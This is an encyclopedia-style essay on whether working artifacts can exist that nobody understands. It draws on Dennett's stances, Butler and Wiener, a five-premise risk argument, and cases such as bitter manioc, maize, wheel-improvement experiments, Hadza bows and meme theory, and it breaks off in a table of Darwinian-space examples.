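# Human understanding of complex technology and the risk of unintelligible artifacts

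## What it means to understand an artifact, and why it might matter

An artifact is something people make for a purpose, such as a hammer, a bridge, a medicine or a computer program. Most people use artifacts they could not explain, and this rarely matters as long as somebody else can. An unintelligible artifact is one that works even though no person or group understands how. Philosophers, engineers and students of cultural evolution have argued about whether such artifacts exist, whether they are becoming more common, and whether a society that relies on them can still control its technology. The worry goes back at least to the 1860s. Artificial intelligence is the newest and largest case, but the same questions apply to recipes, aircraft and power stations.

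### Comprehension and competence

To understand an artifact is to know why it works, well enough to explain it, predict how it will behave in new conditions, and change it on purpose. These three tests should be used together because a person can pass one of them while understanding very little.

Explanation is the easiest to fake, since anyone can memorize a correct account. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that to understand, a person must grasp a correct explanation as well as possess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows the cause, but would keep asking questions until they saw how the pull makes the tides rise and fall.

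A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate which other parts a change in one part will affect. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) uses this ability as a criterion for intelligibility, adapted from one that the philosopher Henk de Regt proposed for scientific theories. Under this criterion, an artifact is intelligible to a person in a given context if that person can recognize the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. A radiologist can foresee how different magnetic fields and radio pulses will alter the image from an MRI scanner, but most patients cannot. Intelligibility in this sense depends on both the machine and the person's skills, so it makes no sense to call a machine intelligible without saying to whom.

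To change an artifact on purpose, a person needs something like a map of what depends on what. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such a map as a set of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. A person who has one can imagine changing one variable and work out how the others would change. Someone who turns dials until the picture improves has also changed the machine, but could not have said beforehand which dial to turn. Feeling that you understand something is also a poor guide to whether you do. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong.

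Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, whether or not anyone knows why the method works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes it from comprehension. *Mental Evolution* (Rathkopf, 2017), a review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, explains the distinction with an example from Dennett. A termite mound can look surprisingly like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, and there are good reasons for the shape of each. Gaudí could state his reasons, reflect on them and improve them, but the termites cannot, which Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". The phrase also applies to machines. The online calculator Wolfram Alpha solves equations, but few people infer from this that it understands mathematics.

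People can also understand the phenomena behind an artifact without being able to build it. The philosophers De Jong and De Haro give the example of the superconducting quantum computer. Physicists understand the phenomena it relies on, but nobody had yet built a large and reliable one when De Jong and De Haro were writing.

De Jong and De Haro (2025) give competence more credit than this. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, they treat skilled operation as one type of understanding, alongside the types needed to design an artifact or find new applications for it. A taxi driver understands a car well enough to drive it, though perhaps not well enough to repair it. Each type comes in degrees, which they propose to assess with what-if questions about changes in the artifact's structure, performance or suitability. This seems right about drivers, but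 they can get by with knowing little about engines because mechanics exist. An artifact becomes worrying only when nobody can answer the kind of what-if questions that a mechanic can answer about a car.

### Whose understanding?

Four situations are easy to confuse. One person may understand an artifact completely. A group may understand it between them, though no single member understands all of it. People may be capable of understanding it, but nobody has done the work. Or nobody may be capable of understanding it.

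A clockmaker who has cut every wheel of a clock and knows what each is for understands the whole clock alone. The classic example of knowledge spread over a group is the pencil. In *I, Pencil*, an essay narrated by a pencil, Read (1958) asserted that not one person on earth knew how to make one, although American factories produced about one and a half billion a year. The wood was cedar from California and Oregon. The graphite came from Ceylon, and workers mixed it with clay from Mississippi and baked it for hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The eraser contained a rubber-like substance made from rapeseed oil and sulfur chloride. Supplying these materials took miners, loggers, chemists, the makers of their tools, and the people who fed them. The president of the pencil company had only a tiny share of the know-how, and no one directed the whole process. Read, who had founded an institute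 to promote free markets, concluded that governments should leave such creative energies alone.

Read's pencil example is limited evidence about comprehension, because he wrote about know-how, and a worker can know how to do a step without knowing why it is necessary. A group understands the pencil only if, for each step, someone in the group can explain what the step does and what would happen without it. This is plausible for pencils. Read remarked that it would take pages to explain fully why the middle of the metal band has no black nickel on it, which implies that someone could explain it. Understanding is also easier to divide among people because the parts have little to do with one another. The person who lays the lead in the groove needs a slat of the right size but doesn't need to know about forestry.

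Suppose a device works, and each of its components comes from a supplier who understands that component, but nobody can explain why this arrangement works and a slightly different one does not. Someone who keeps asking why a part of the pencil is there will eventually find a person who can explain it, but for this device the only answer is that versions without the part did worse. Adding more component specialists would not help, because the missing knowledge is about how the components work together.

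Such a device might still be explainable, and the people who could explain it may simply have lacked the time, money or reason to try. Or it might be impossible to explain, because an explanation would have more steps than people could follow or keep in mind together. These situations look the same from outside, since a failed attempt shows that explaining the device is hard but not that it is impossible. Both differ from epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, even if a colleague does. In both situations, someone who must decide today whether to trust the device has no explanation to rely on.

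### Three ways to predict a machine

People who cannot explain a machine still have to predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to a thing's actual physical state, as when someone predicts that a branch will break when the snow comes. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physical details and assuming that each part will do its job. A radio engineer can predict a circuit's behavior from its wiring diagram by assuming that every resistor and transistor works. Users do something similar with less knowledge. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalled Dennett's example of a traveler who relies on the alarm clock in a motel room without attending to how it works. Taking the intentional stance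 means treating the thing as a rational agent, ascribing goals and information to it, and working out the most sensible thing for it to do.

Dennett's main example was a chess computer. In principle, someone could predict its moves by tracing the electricity through its circuits, but the number of variables would overwhelm any human calculator. Someone who could follow its program could also predict its moves, but in 1971 Dennett already judged the best chess machines "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". An opponent did best to assume that the machine would make a good move, and to look for that move.

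*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) explains that people move from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, because each is more efficient than the last. When predictions go wrong, they fall back in the opposite order. Someone whose machine does something senseless would normally turn to its design. If the machine is too complicated for the design stance, they can only try to predict its behavior from its physics, and nobody can do that calculation for such a machine.

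Dennett linked each stance to a role. The machine's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance. Someone who has only the intentional stance can therefore play against the machine and predict it fairly well, but can improve it only by trial and error. They will also miss flaws in the design until the machine surprises them, because anyone taking the intentional stance assumes the design is good. By the three tests of comprehension, they can roughly predict the machine in familiar conditions and give thin explanations of its moves ("it took the bishop because that wins a piece"), but they don't know where it will fail or what to change.

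Vermaas and colleagues found two readings of the design stance in Dennett's work. On the weaker reading, a person using the stance assumes only that the parts have functions. On the stronger one, they also assume that a designer intended those functions and had reasons for them. The difference matters for an artifact whose details nobody chose for a reason. An investigator can't ask a designer about those details and has to work out what the parts do, much as an anatomist works out what an organ does.

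### Butler and Wiener

On June 13, 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote it less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed regarding machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He thought the watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct.

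Nobody in Butler's story intends the outcome. People improve machines because the improvements serve them, and more and more people spend their lives tending machines, until people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well treated but no longer in charge. Butler conceded that machines depended on people to reproduce them, but thought that even this might change, since it was in people's interest to change it. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and said that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. He later developed these ideas in the novel *Erewhon*, according to a newspaper article in the Papers Past archive.

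Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that many early forecasts of machine evolution relied on an outdated belief that evolution drives life toward ever greater perfection. Butler's confidence that machines would eventually be supreme partly reflects this belief, but his observation about usefulness does not depend on it. People can shape a line of machines through many choices, each sensible by itself, without choosing where the line leads.

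A central idea in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is that the makers of machines would fail to understand them, which Butler did not suggest. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was answering people who dismissed Butler's prediction by arguing that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it.

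His evidence was a type of program that learned to play checkers. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as piece mobility and chose the move with the highest total. The programmer of a learning program also supplied the factors, but the program periodically reviewed its past wins and losses, worked out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and used those in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could outplay its programmer.

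Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand, sooner or later, any machine they can make, but he worried about the delay. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to prevent harm. An off switch does not solve this problem, because a person must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they cannot feel what position their body is in.

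### The argument in five premises

Together these ideas yield an argument that unintelligible artifacts could endanger the people who make them.

1. Artifacts can work well though nobody understands them. This is competence without comprehension, with the "nobody" taken strictly: it covers every maker and every specialist, separately and together. A pencil does not qualify, and neither does a car whose driver has never looked under the hood.

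2. Such artifacts are growing more common and more important, because performance brings rewards and intelligibility does not. Buyers pay for a product that works better. A company that holds back a working product until its engineers can explain it gives its rivals time to sell theirs.

3. Makers without understanding can select only by outward results, so selection replaces foresight. They try variants, keep those that perform well and discard the others, without knowing what happens inside. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers ordinarily have some understanding of what they build and can predict what a given change will do, which is why technology can advance in large, deliberate leaps. Without that understanding, change comes closer to a Darwinian process, one driven by variation, inheritance and differences in how often variants are copied. Dennett, in Rathkopf's account, thinks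 that human culture long moved away from such blind change and that parts of it are now moving back.

4. What selection favors can differ from what is good for people. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which fills its owner's warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

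5. Makers without understanding cannot foresee the harm, or correct it in time. The owner of the bottle factory may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Seeing the harm coming would have required knowledge of what the process was going to do, and repairing it would require knowledge of which part to change.

The conclusion is that unintelligible artifacts can lead culture and technology to evolve in ways that harm the artifacts' makers, who would notice too late or not know what to change. The argument does not require machines with wishes of their own or makers who intend harm.

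## Traditional techniques that work though nobody knows why

People relied on techniques they could not explain long before they had complicated machines. Many recipes and bows, which also count as artifacts, worked well for centuries before anyone knew the chemistry or physics involved. They are the oldest evidence for the argument's first premise, that artifacts can work well though nobody understands them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected many such cases in *The Secret of Our Success*, where he argues that humans owe their success as a species less to individual cleverness than to the skills and customs they copy from one another.

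### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root first domesticated in the Americas. It yields well in poor soil and survives drought, but its "bitter" varieties contain cyanogenic glucosides, which release hydrogen cyanide when eaten. Extracts from Henrich's book in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* describe two kinds of poisoning. Acute poisoning causes vomiting and diarrhea. Chronic poisoning develops over years of eating manioc that tastes fine, and can cause goiter, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs.

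The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on bitter varieties of cassava, although they could grow kinds with little cyanide (Wilson and Dufour, *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, 2002). The anthropologist Darna Dufour thinks higher yields may explain the preference. She also found that Tukanoan women choose a variety mainly by the food they intend to make from it (*Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, 2017).

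Making the root safe takes several days. The women scrape and grate it, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid into a drink. The starch and fiber have to sit for two more days before the women bake them into bread. In an intact root, the main toxin, linamarin, and linamarase, an enzyme that breaks it down, sit in separate compartments of the cells. Grating crushes the cells and brings the two together, which is why *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* rates pounding or crushing as the most effective way to remove the glucosides. The cyanide this releases must then escape, so the order of the steps and the time allowed for them matter too.

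Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who tries to work out for herself which steps in detoxifying manioc are necessary. She assumes the purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and she finds that boiling alone does this and that nobody vomits after eating the manioc. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on detoxification, so skipping the other steps saves her a lot of work, but years or decades later her family begins to fall ill. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that a person cannot easily infer what each step does, how the steps depend on one another, or which of them matter. The mother can carry out the procedure perfectly, but she doesn't understand it well enough to change it safely.

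The cooks do have reasons, however. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin suspected that the final wait improved the bread, and wrote to Dufour to ask. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they report Dufour's reply that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that Tukanoans often commented on how well a woman made bread in these respects. They conclude that the procedure is less mysterious than Henrich suggests. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and with it the bitterness and the immediate sickness, so anyone can see that they work. The last step takes time but little effort, and people do it for the flavor. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like the flavor only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

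This objection counts against Henrich's claim that people keep such traditions on faith, but it does not refute the first premise. Cooks who let the dough rest for its taste do not know that the rest also protects their legs. If someone showed them a quicker way to get the same taste, they would have no reason to refuse it. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, raises a different doubt, that Tukanoans may have stayed healthy because their bodies evolved to eliminate cyanide, but it offers no evidence. Dufour and colleagues did measure the cyanide in the food after each stage, and found that it fell every time and ended at a negligible amount.

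Experiments on copying suggest how steps that nobody can justify might survive. Psychologists show someone how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and include some actions that plainly do nothing. Children and adults tend to copy the useless actions too, even when they are alone or the experimenter has told them not to. The tendency grows stronger with age if the box is puzzling enough. This copying would have preserved the resting of manioc dough whether or not anyone liked the taste.

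Faithful copying would also preserve steps that achieve nothing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes Henrich on the arrows of Tierra del Fuego, which take 14 steps, seven tools and six materials to make. A right-handed archer must use feathers from the bird's left wing, and Henrich asks whether this matters. Dennett uses another of Henrich's cases to illustrate competence without comprehension. According to *Mental Evolution*, an Aboriginal group in eastern Australia ate flour ground from the hard spore cases of a fern, and followed an elaborate recipe to prepare it. Only a few of the steps made the food digestible, and nobody in the group knew exactly which ones.

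Henrich goes further, suggesting that understanding can sometimes do harm. Naskapi hunters in Labrador decided where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so hunters do best by choosing places at random, which people are bad at. The cracks may have made the choice random. A hunter who realized that the bone predicted nothing would probably have gone back to following hunches. The explanation is ingenious, but Henrich says only that the cracks were "probably" random, and he gives no figures comparing hunters who used the bones with hunters who did not.

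### The wheel experiment

Nobody recorded how these techniques developed, which weakens all these cases as evidence. Some early cook may have understood a good deal about manioc, for example. Researchers disagree about how much understanding to assume. According to the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, people improve technology by reasoning about cause and effect, while the "cultural niche" hypothesis is that they can keep and combine small improvements over generations without knowing why they work.

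In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi watched a technology improve. The technology was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one meter long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible wheels. Students in Lille, France, worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds, and earned money both for their own wheels and for the next person's.

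The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its center of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The wheel gets a better push at the start if its center of mass begins high and toward the downhill side. But moving a weight outward to shift the center of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested whether they understood inertia and five whether they understood the center of mass.

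In the first 14 chains, the average speed of each student's last wheel rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved more than 70 percent of the possible improvement. Understanding did not improve. The first students scored 4.60 out of ten on average, and the last scored 4.47.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, of up to 340 characters, that completed the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when...". Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 got a theory about inertia, 17 got one about the center of mass, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got something irrelevant.

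Students who read an incomplete theory tried a narrower range of wheels. Those who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on the questions about inertia but worse on those about the center of mass, probably because people who build only balanced wheels never see what an unbalanced one can do. Students who had read about the center of mass showed the reverse pattern. Some students who had read no theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too did better on inertia and worse on the center of mass.

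The students did search sensibly, however, tending to try wheels whose center of mass lay in the middle or toward the upper downhill side. Derex and colleagues had no doubt that narrowing the search this way sped up the improvement. Their experiment therefore shows that a device can get better while its makers' understanding stays the same, but not that understanding contributes nothing.

### The case for technical reasoning

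François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon believe that technological progress depends heavily on technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new ones. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of their response, identifies a flaw in the test of understanding, where one of the three answers, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often would have chosen it around a third of the time and lost those points regardless of what they knew. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests that left out this option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

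A third group, in Gothenburg, ran the experiment with 90 people (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They kept the ten pairs but removed the "no difference" answer, and they also graded the theories that participants wrote. Scores on the pairs were unrelated to wheel speed, but the theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. They also doubt that students moving sliders on a computer can reveal much about ancient toolmakers, who handled their materials from childhood and depended on the results for food.

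These studies undermine the claim that understanding did not improve in Lille. They don't show that better understanding made the wheels faster, because a person who receives good wheels from a predecessor may learn from them why they are good. To find out what reasoning contributes, an experimenter has to prevent people from reasoning and see how much improvement remains.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran two experiments with 900 people for *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*. Some participants adjusted a wheel on a screen and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders and were not told about a wheel, although the same physics determined their pay. For the rest, the researchers had randomly assigned a fixed payment to each setting of the sliders, so there was no pattern to find. These people could only try settings, copy those that had paid well, and pass them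 on.

Payments rose over the generations in all three groups. In the first experiment they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation with random payments, and by 1.6 pence when the sliders followed the physics of the wheel. People who had a pattern to discover earned roughly 11 pence more from the start, partly by luck, because beginners tend to set all four sliders to the same position and a balanced wheel always rolls. In the second experiment Saral and colleagues removed this advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The gap shrank to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. Seeing the wheel roll did not help people more than using the sliders alone.

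This experiment is the best evidence in the dispute because it was designed to separate improvement from understanding. Copying and keeping what works is enough for some progress even when there is nothing to understand, and reasoning makes the early progress faster. But five generations adjusting four sliders cannot show whether copying alone could ever produce something as complicated as a bow.

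### Hadza bows

Bows made by the Hadza of northern Tanzania allow a test with real makers. The Hadza hunt with these bows, and more than 95 percent of the men own one. Researchers who filmed ten Hadza men shooting found that the bows were efficient, transferring about 70 percent of their stored energy to the arrow, similar to published figures for modern recurve bows.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied how much Hadza bow makers understood about their bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Harris and Wood lived with the Hadza for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to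 draw, or if the string sat farther from the wood. The researchers then compared the answers with the results of engineering studies.

The makers understood only some of the trade-offs. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to make the bow shoot better. Harris told ASU News that the two hypotheses should not be treated as mutually exclusive, because the makers understood some key features of the bow better than others.

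The age result is the most telling, because if decades of making and using bows taught people how they work, a man of 70 should know more than a man of 20. However, the interviews test only what a person can predict in words, and a craftsman may feel with his hands that a stave is wrong without being able to answer a question about it. They also don't show whether the people who first developed the bow understood it better or worse than their descendants do. They do show that a community can go on making an excellent tool when its members understand only part of how it works.

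The first premise requires that nobody understands the artifact. Bows no longer meet this condition, because engineers understand them quite well, but parts of their design probably met it before there were engineers. Manioc met it more clearly, since nobody could have explained the chemistry before chemists identified the compounds. Scientists eventually explained both. These cases show that people can do without an explanation for a very long time, but they give no reason to think that some working artifacts are impossible to explain.

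### What happens when a technique moves

A technique that nobody understands can be safe where it developed and dangerous elsewhere. Maize is the best-known example. People in ancient Mexico soaked it in water made alkaline with ground burnt seashells. This treatment, called nixtamalization, releases niacin, a vitamin the body gets very little of from untreated maize. People who live mostly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a disease that damages the skin, the gut and the mind and can kill.

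The Spanish conquerors adopted maize without the practice of soaking it with burnt shells, and Europeans and Americans ate untreated maize for about four hundred years. Official statistics cited by Slate Star Codex put the American toll at three million cases of vitamin deficiency disease and up to 100,000 deaths. Scientists identified the missing vitamin only in 1937, and to anyone who did not know about it, the soaking looked like a local habit. The people who could have recommended the treatment did not know what it prevented, because it had kept them from getting the disease.

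Manioc reached Africa in the sixteenth century, and Henrich notes that cyanide poisoning from it is still a serious health problem there. However, Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022), in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*, report that rural Africans soon learned to remove the toxins by drying and fermenting the roots. Bitter roots cause vomiting soon after a meal, which gave them a strong hint that something was wrong. Europeans, who received maize without the knowledge of how to prepare it, had no such warning, since untreated maize tastes fine and does no immediate harm.

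Poisoning can also return where people already know the procedure. In 1981 the physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique. According to his account, quoted in a reader's comment on the essay by Mercier and Morin, everyone in the area knew that manioc needed three days of processing, and nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed across the country, and the government began to pay record prices for processed manioc. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate raw roots from the field. Mercier replied that this looked like acute poisoning, from which people could learn why the rule existed, whereas Henrich's argument concerns slow poisoning. Even so, the farmers had no experience of what happened to people who broke the rule. A fuller understanding might not have saved them, since very hungry people may take a risk they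 understand.

These cases suggest that long use can make an unexplained technique reasonably safe if its harms have had time to appear and if those harms affect which versions people go on copying. Henrich thinks that Tukanoan methods improved because people imitated healthier and more successful families, and this could work even if nobody connected the illness with the food. Such imitation works badly when a harm is slow, rare or easy to blame on something else. Time alone is not enough, since Europeans ate untreated maize for four centuries without arriving at the Mexican solution.

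Conditions must also stay much the same, because a long record of safety applies only to the diets, crop varieties and prices under which people built it up. In Mozambique, one bad harvest and a change in prices were enough to take people outside those conditions. Someone who knows why a technique works can often tell which changes matter, but someone who knows only that it has always worked cannot, and may not even notice that an important condition has changed.

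The wheel experiments avoided this difficulty because every participant saw the wheel's speed within moments of releasing it, and only speed counted. If the fastest wheels had slowly damaged the track, participants would have kept choosing them, because the screen would not have shown the damage. Amazonian cooks had thousands of years in which such hidden harm could become apparent. A company that sells a new product to millions of people within a year has no comparable record to rely on, and neither does an engineer who adopts a design found by automated search.

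## Dennett on memes, and on culture becoming less and then more Darwinian

Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) is partly a history of how people came to understand the things they make, and how they may be ceasing to. In his account, early humans copied words, tools and customs with little idea why any of them worked, like a cook who follows a recipe without knowing which steps matter. Their descendants learned to criticize what they had inherited and to design things on purpose. Dennett thinks scientists and engineers have now begun to leave some design work to automatic processes that resemble natural selection, and to accept results that nobody understands. If he is right, the argument's third premise, that selection takes over where foresight is missing, describes a change already under way.

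### Memes and natural selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), defining it as "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation" (quoted in Plato and the Nerd's *Top Down Intelligent Design*). His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). For Dennett, a meme is any way of doing or making something that people pick up through their senses rather than inherit through their genes.

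His favorite example is the word. In Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Dennett describes how a child acquires a word. At first hearing, it is only a distinctive sound. By the third, it is a familiar sound in a recognizable setting, and the child may start to say it, so that other people hear it too. People also copy words accurately, because a language has a limited stock of speech sounds and a listener who hears a slurred word usually repeats it without the slur. Dennett argues that without some correction of this kind, small errors would accumulate faster than selection could remove them, and no improvement would last.

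*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the offspring of successful individuals tend to be successful too. These conditions don't mention genes, so they could also apply to memes. Darwin thought that words undergo natural selection, with shorter and easier forms replacing others.

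Dennett took the example of fishing boats from the French philosopher Alain, and the engineer Edward Lee repeats it in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM). Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. The copies varied, and a very badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it. Alain concluded that the sea fashioned the boats. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, and good boats could result even if no builder knew why one hull was safer than another. But the sea removes only boats that fail badly. A builder choosing between two boats that have both come home must use some judgment.

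A meme's fitness depends on how often people copy it, whether or not it does them good. Dennett compares memes to germs, which compete for hosts and can flourish while making them ill. The most disturbing case in *Mental Evolution*, Rathkopf's review of the book, is copycat suicide. News of one teenager's suicide appears to raise the probability of others in the same country for weeks or months, even after researchers control for common causes. Such behavior clearly doesn't spread because it helps people have children or because they see merit in it. The explanation in terms of memes is that the idea is good at spreading among human brains. Rathkopf admits that this explanation is thin, because social psychologists would still have to find out why the idea spreads so well.

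Dawkins's description of replicators as "selfish" can suggest that memes control the people who carry them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this suggestion as an incidental effect of the metaphor. A historian can describe the same events in science as hypotheses competing for room in scientists' minds or as scientists choosing the hypotheses that predict best.

Being hard to understand may even help a practice to spread. Dennett (2014), in *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, reports on a workshop he convened in Santa Fe for ten researchers from rival traditions. Two of them, the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Robert Boyd, agreed on this point. Sperber believes that people find it easier to trust something they don't fully understand, because they cannot judge it on its merits, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, buyers and users might sometimes prefer unintelligible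 artifacts.

### Do people really copy?

Sperber nevertheless rejects the theory of memes. He argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that one cultural item can lead to another very similar one without the second inheriting its form from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with cake. A guest eats a slice of Victoria sponge, likes it, and goes home to bake one from a recipe she already knew. Eating the host's cake led her to bake a similar one, but she did not copy it. If the host had slightly improved the recipe, the improvement would not appear in her cake, and selection can build up a complicated design only if improvements pass from one copy to the next.

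Sperber believes that much of culture spreads by people reconstructing what they see or hear from what they already know. For instance, an experienced cook of Indian food who tastes a new dal can produce something close to it without working out the recipe. Because people share many habits of thought, they arrive at similar results, which Sperber calls attractors when they recur.

The philosopher Tim Lewens has also argued that meme theory makes sense only if memes replicate in a strict sense. Rathkopf illustrates why this matters with the example of a phone app that recognizes songs. Someone hears a song, identifies it with the app and buys it. The new file derives from the studio recording, not from the copy they heard. Dennett does not see this as a problem and replies that the copy they heard at least did "a bit of midwifery". His reply helps explain why a song becomes popular, but it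 explains poorly how a design improves, since a change in the copy someone heard would never reach the copy they bought.

Dennett has a better reply for cases like spelling. When a teacher misspells a word and a student writes it down correctly, Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson deny that the student has copied it faithfully, because she used a rule to correct what she saw. Dennett thinks she has, because she recognized which word the teacher meant and reproduced it. Rathkopf finds this convincing where people agree about what counts as the same thing, as they do with spelling. In fashion they often disagree, and then a style's success depends more on accidents of individual judgment than on the style itself. Biologists call this kind of change drift. Drift cannot explain why anything works well, and the need to explain that was Dennett's main reason for believing in memes.

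Culture may not need individuals to copy accurately. In a mathematical model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, people are bad at working out what others have in mind but tend to adopt whatever version is most common. This corrects for many of their errors, and the population as a whole passes on roughly the mix of versions it received. But the less accurate the copying, the stronger selection has to be to preserve an improvement. Henrich and Boyd are confident that selection in culture is strong enough, though a model can show only that the process is possible.

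In a more recent objection, Lewens (2024) returns to the Tukanoans in *Cultural Selection* and argues that blind imitation cannot explain how an effective way of processing manioc originated. An explanation must also include people learning with some judgment, and the general taste for fermented food. This fits what Dufour told Mercier and Morin about the bread. It suggests that even the standard example of blind cultural evolution was only partly blind, though the cooks still could not have explained why their bread was safe.

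### Darwinian spaces

Dennett describes such mixed cases using an approach from Godfrey-Smith, who asks how closely a process resembles the clearest examples of natural selection, and in which respects, rather than whether it is natural selection. Offspring may resemble their parents more or less faithfully. Success may depend on an individual's own qualities or on luck. Small changes may have small effects, so that a population can improve step by step, or erratic effects, so that it gets stuck. Each respect becomes an axis of a diagram, called a Darwinian space, with the clearest examples in one corner. Since a drawing has room for only three axes, the reader usually assumes that the process scores high on everything else.

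A population can move within the space over time. The cells of the human body descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another. Body cells still vary and multiply, but even a vigorous skin cell has no chance of founding the next generation, simply because it is in the skin. Godfrey-Smith calls this movement away from the Darwinian corner de-Darwinizing. In cancer, cells begin to compete again.

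Dennett's diagram for culture has three axes. The first is how much people comprehend the changes in their culture. The second runs from finding new variants by chance to finding them by directed search, and the third runs from bottom-up change, which nobody is in charge of, to top-down control. Each goes from 0 to 1, and the most Darwinian processes lie near 0 on all three. In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, Godfrey-Smith prefers a slightly different set: comprehension, centralization, and the size of the jumps by which things change.

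Here is where four cases fall in Dennett's version.

| Case | Comprehension | Search | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift in pronunciation | Almost none | Chance | Bottom-up |
| A mathematician's proof in number theory | High | Directed | Top-down |
| The fern-flour recipe from eastern Australia | Low | Probably mixed | Bottom-up |
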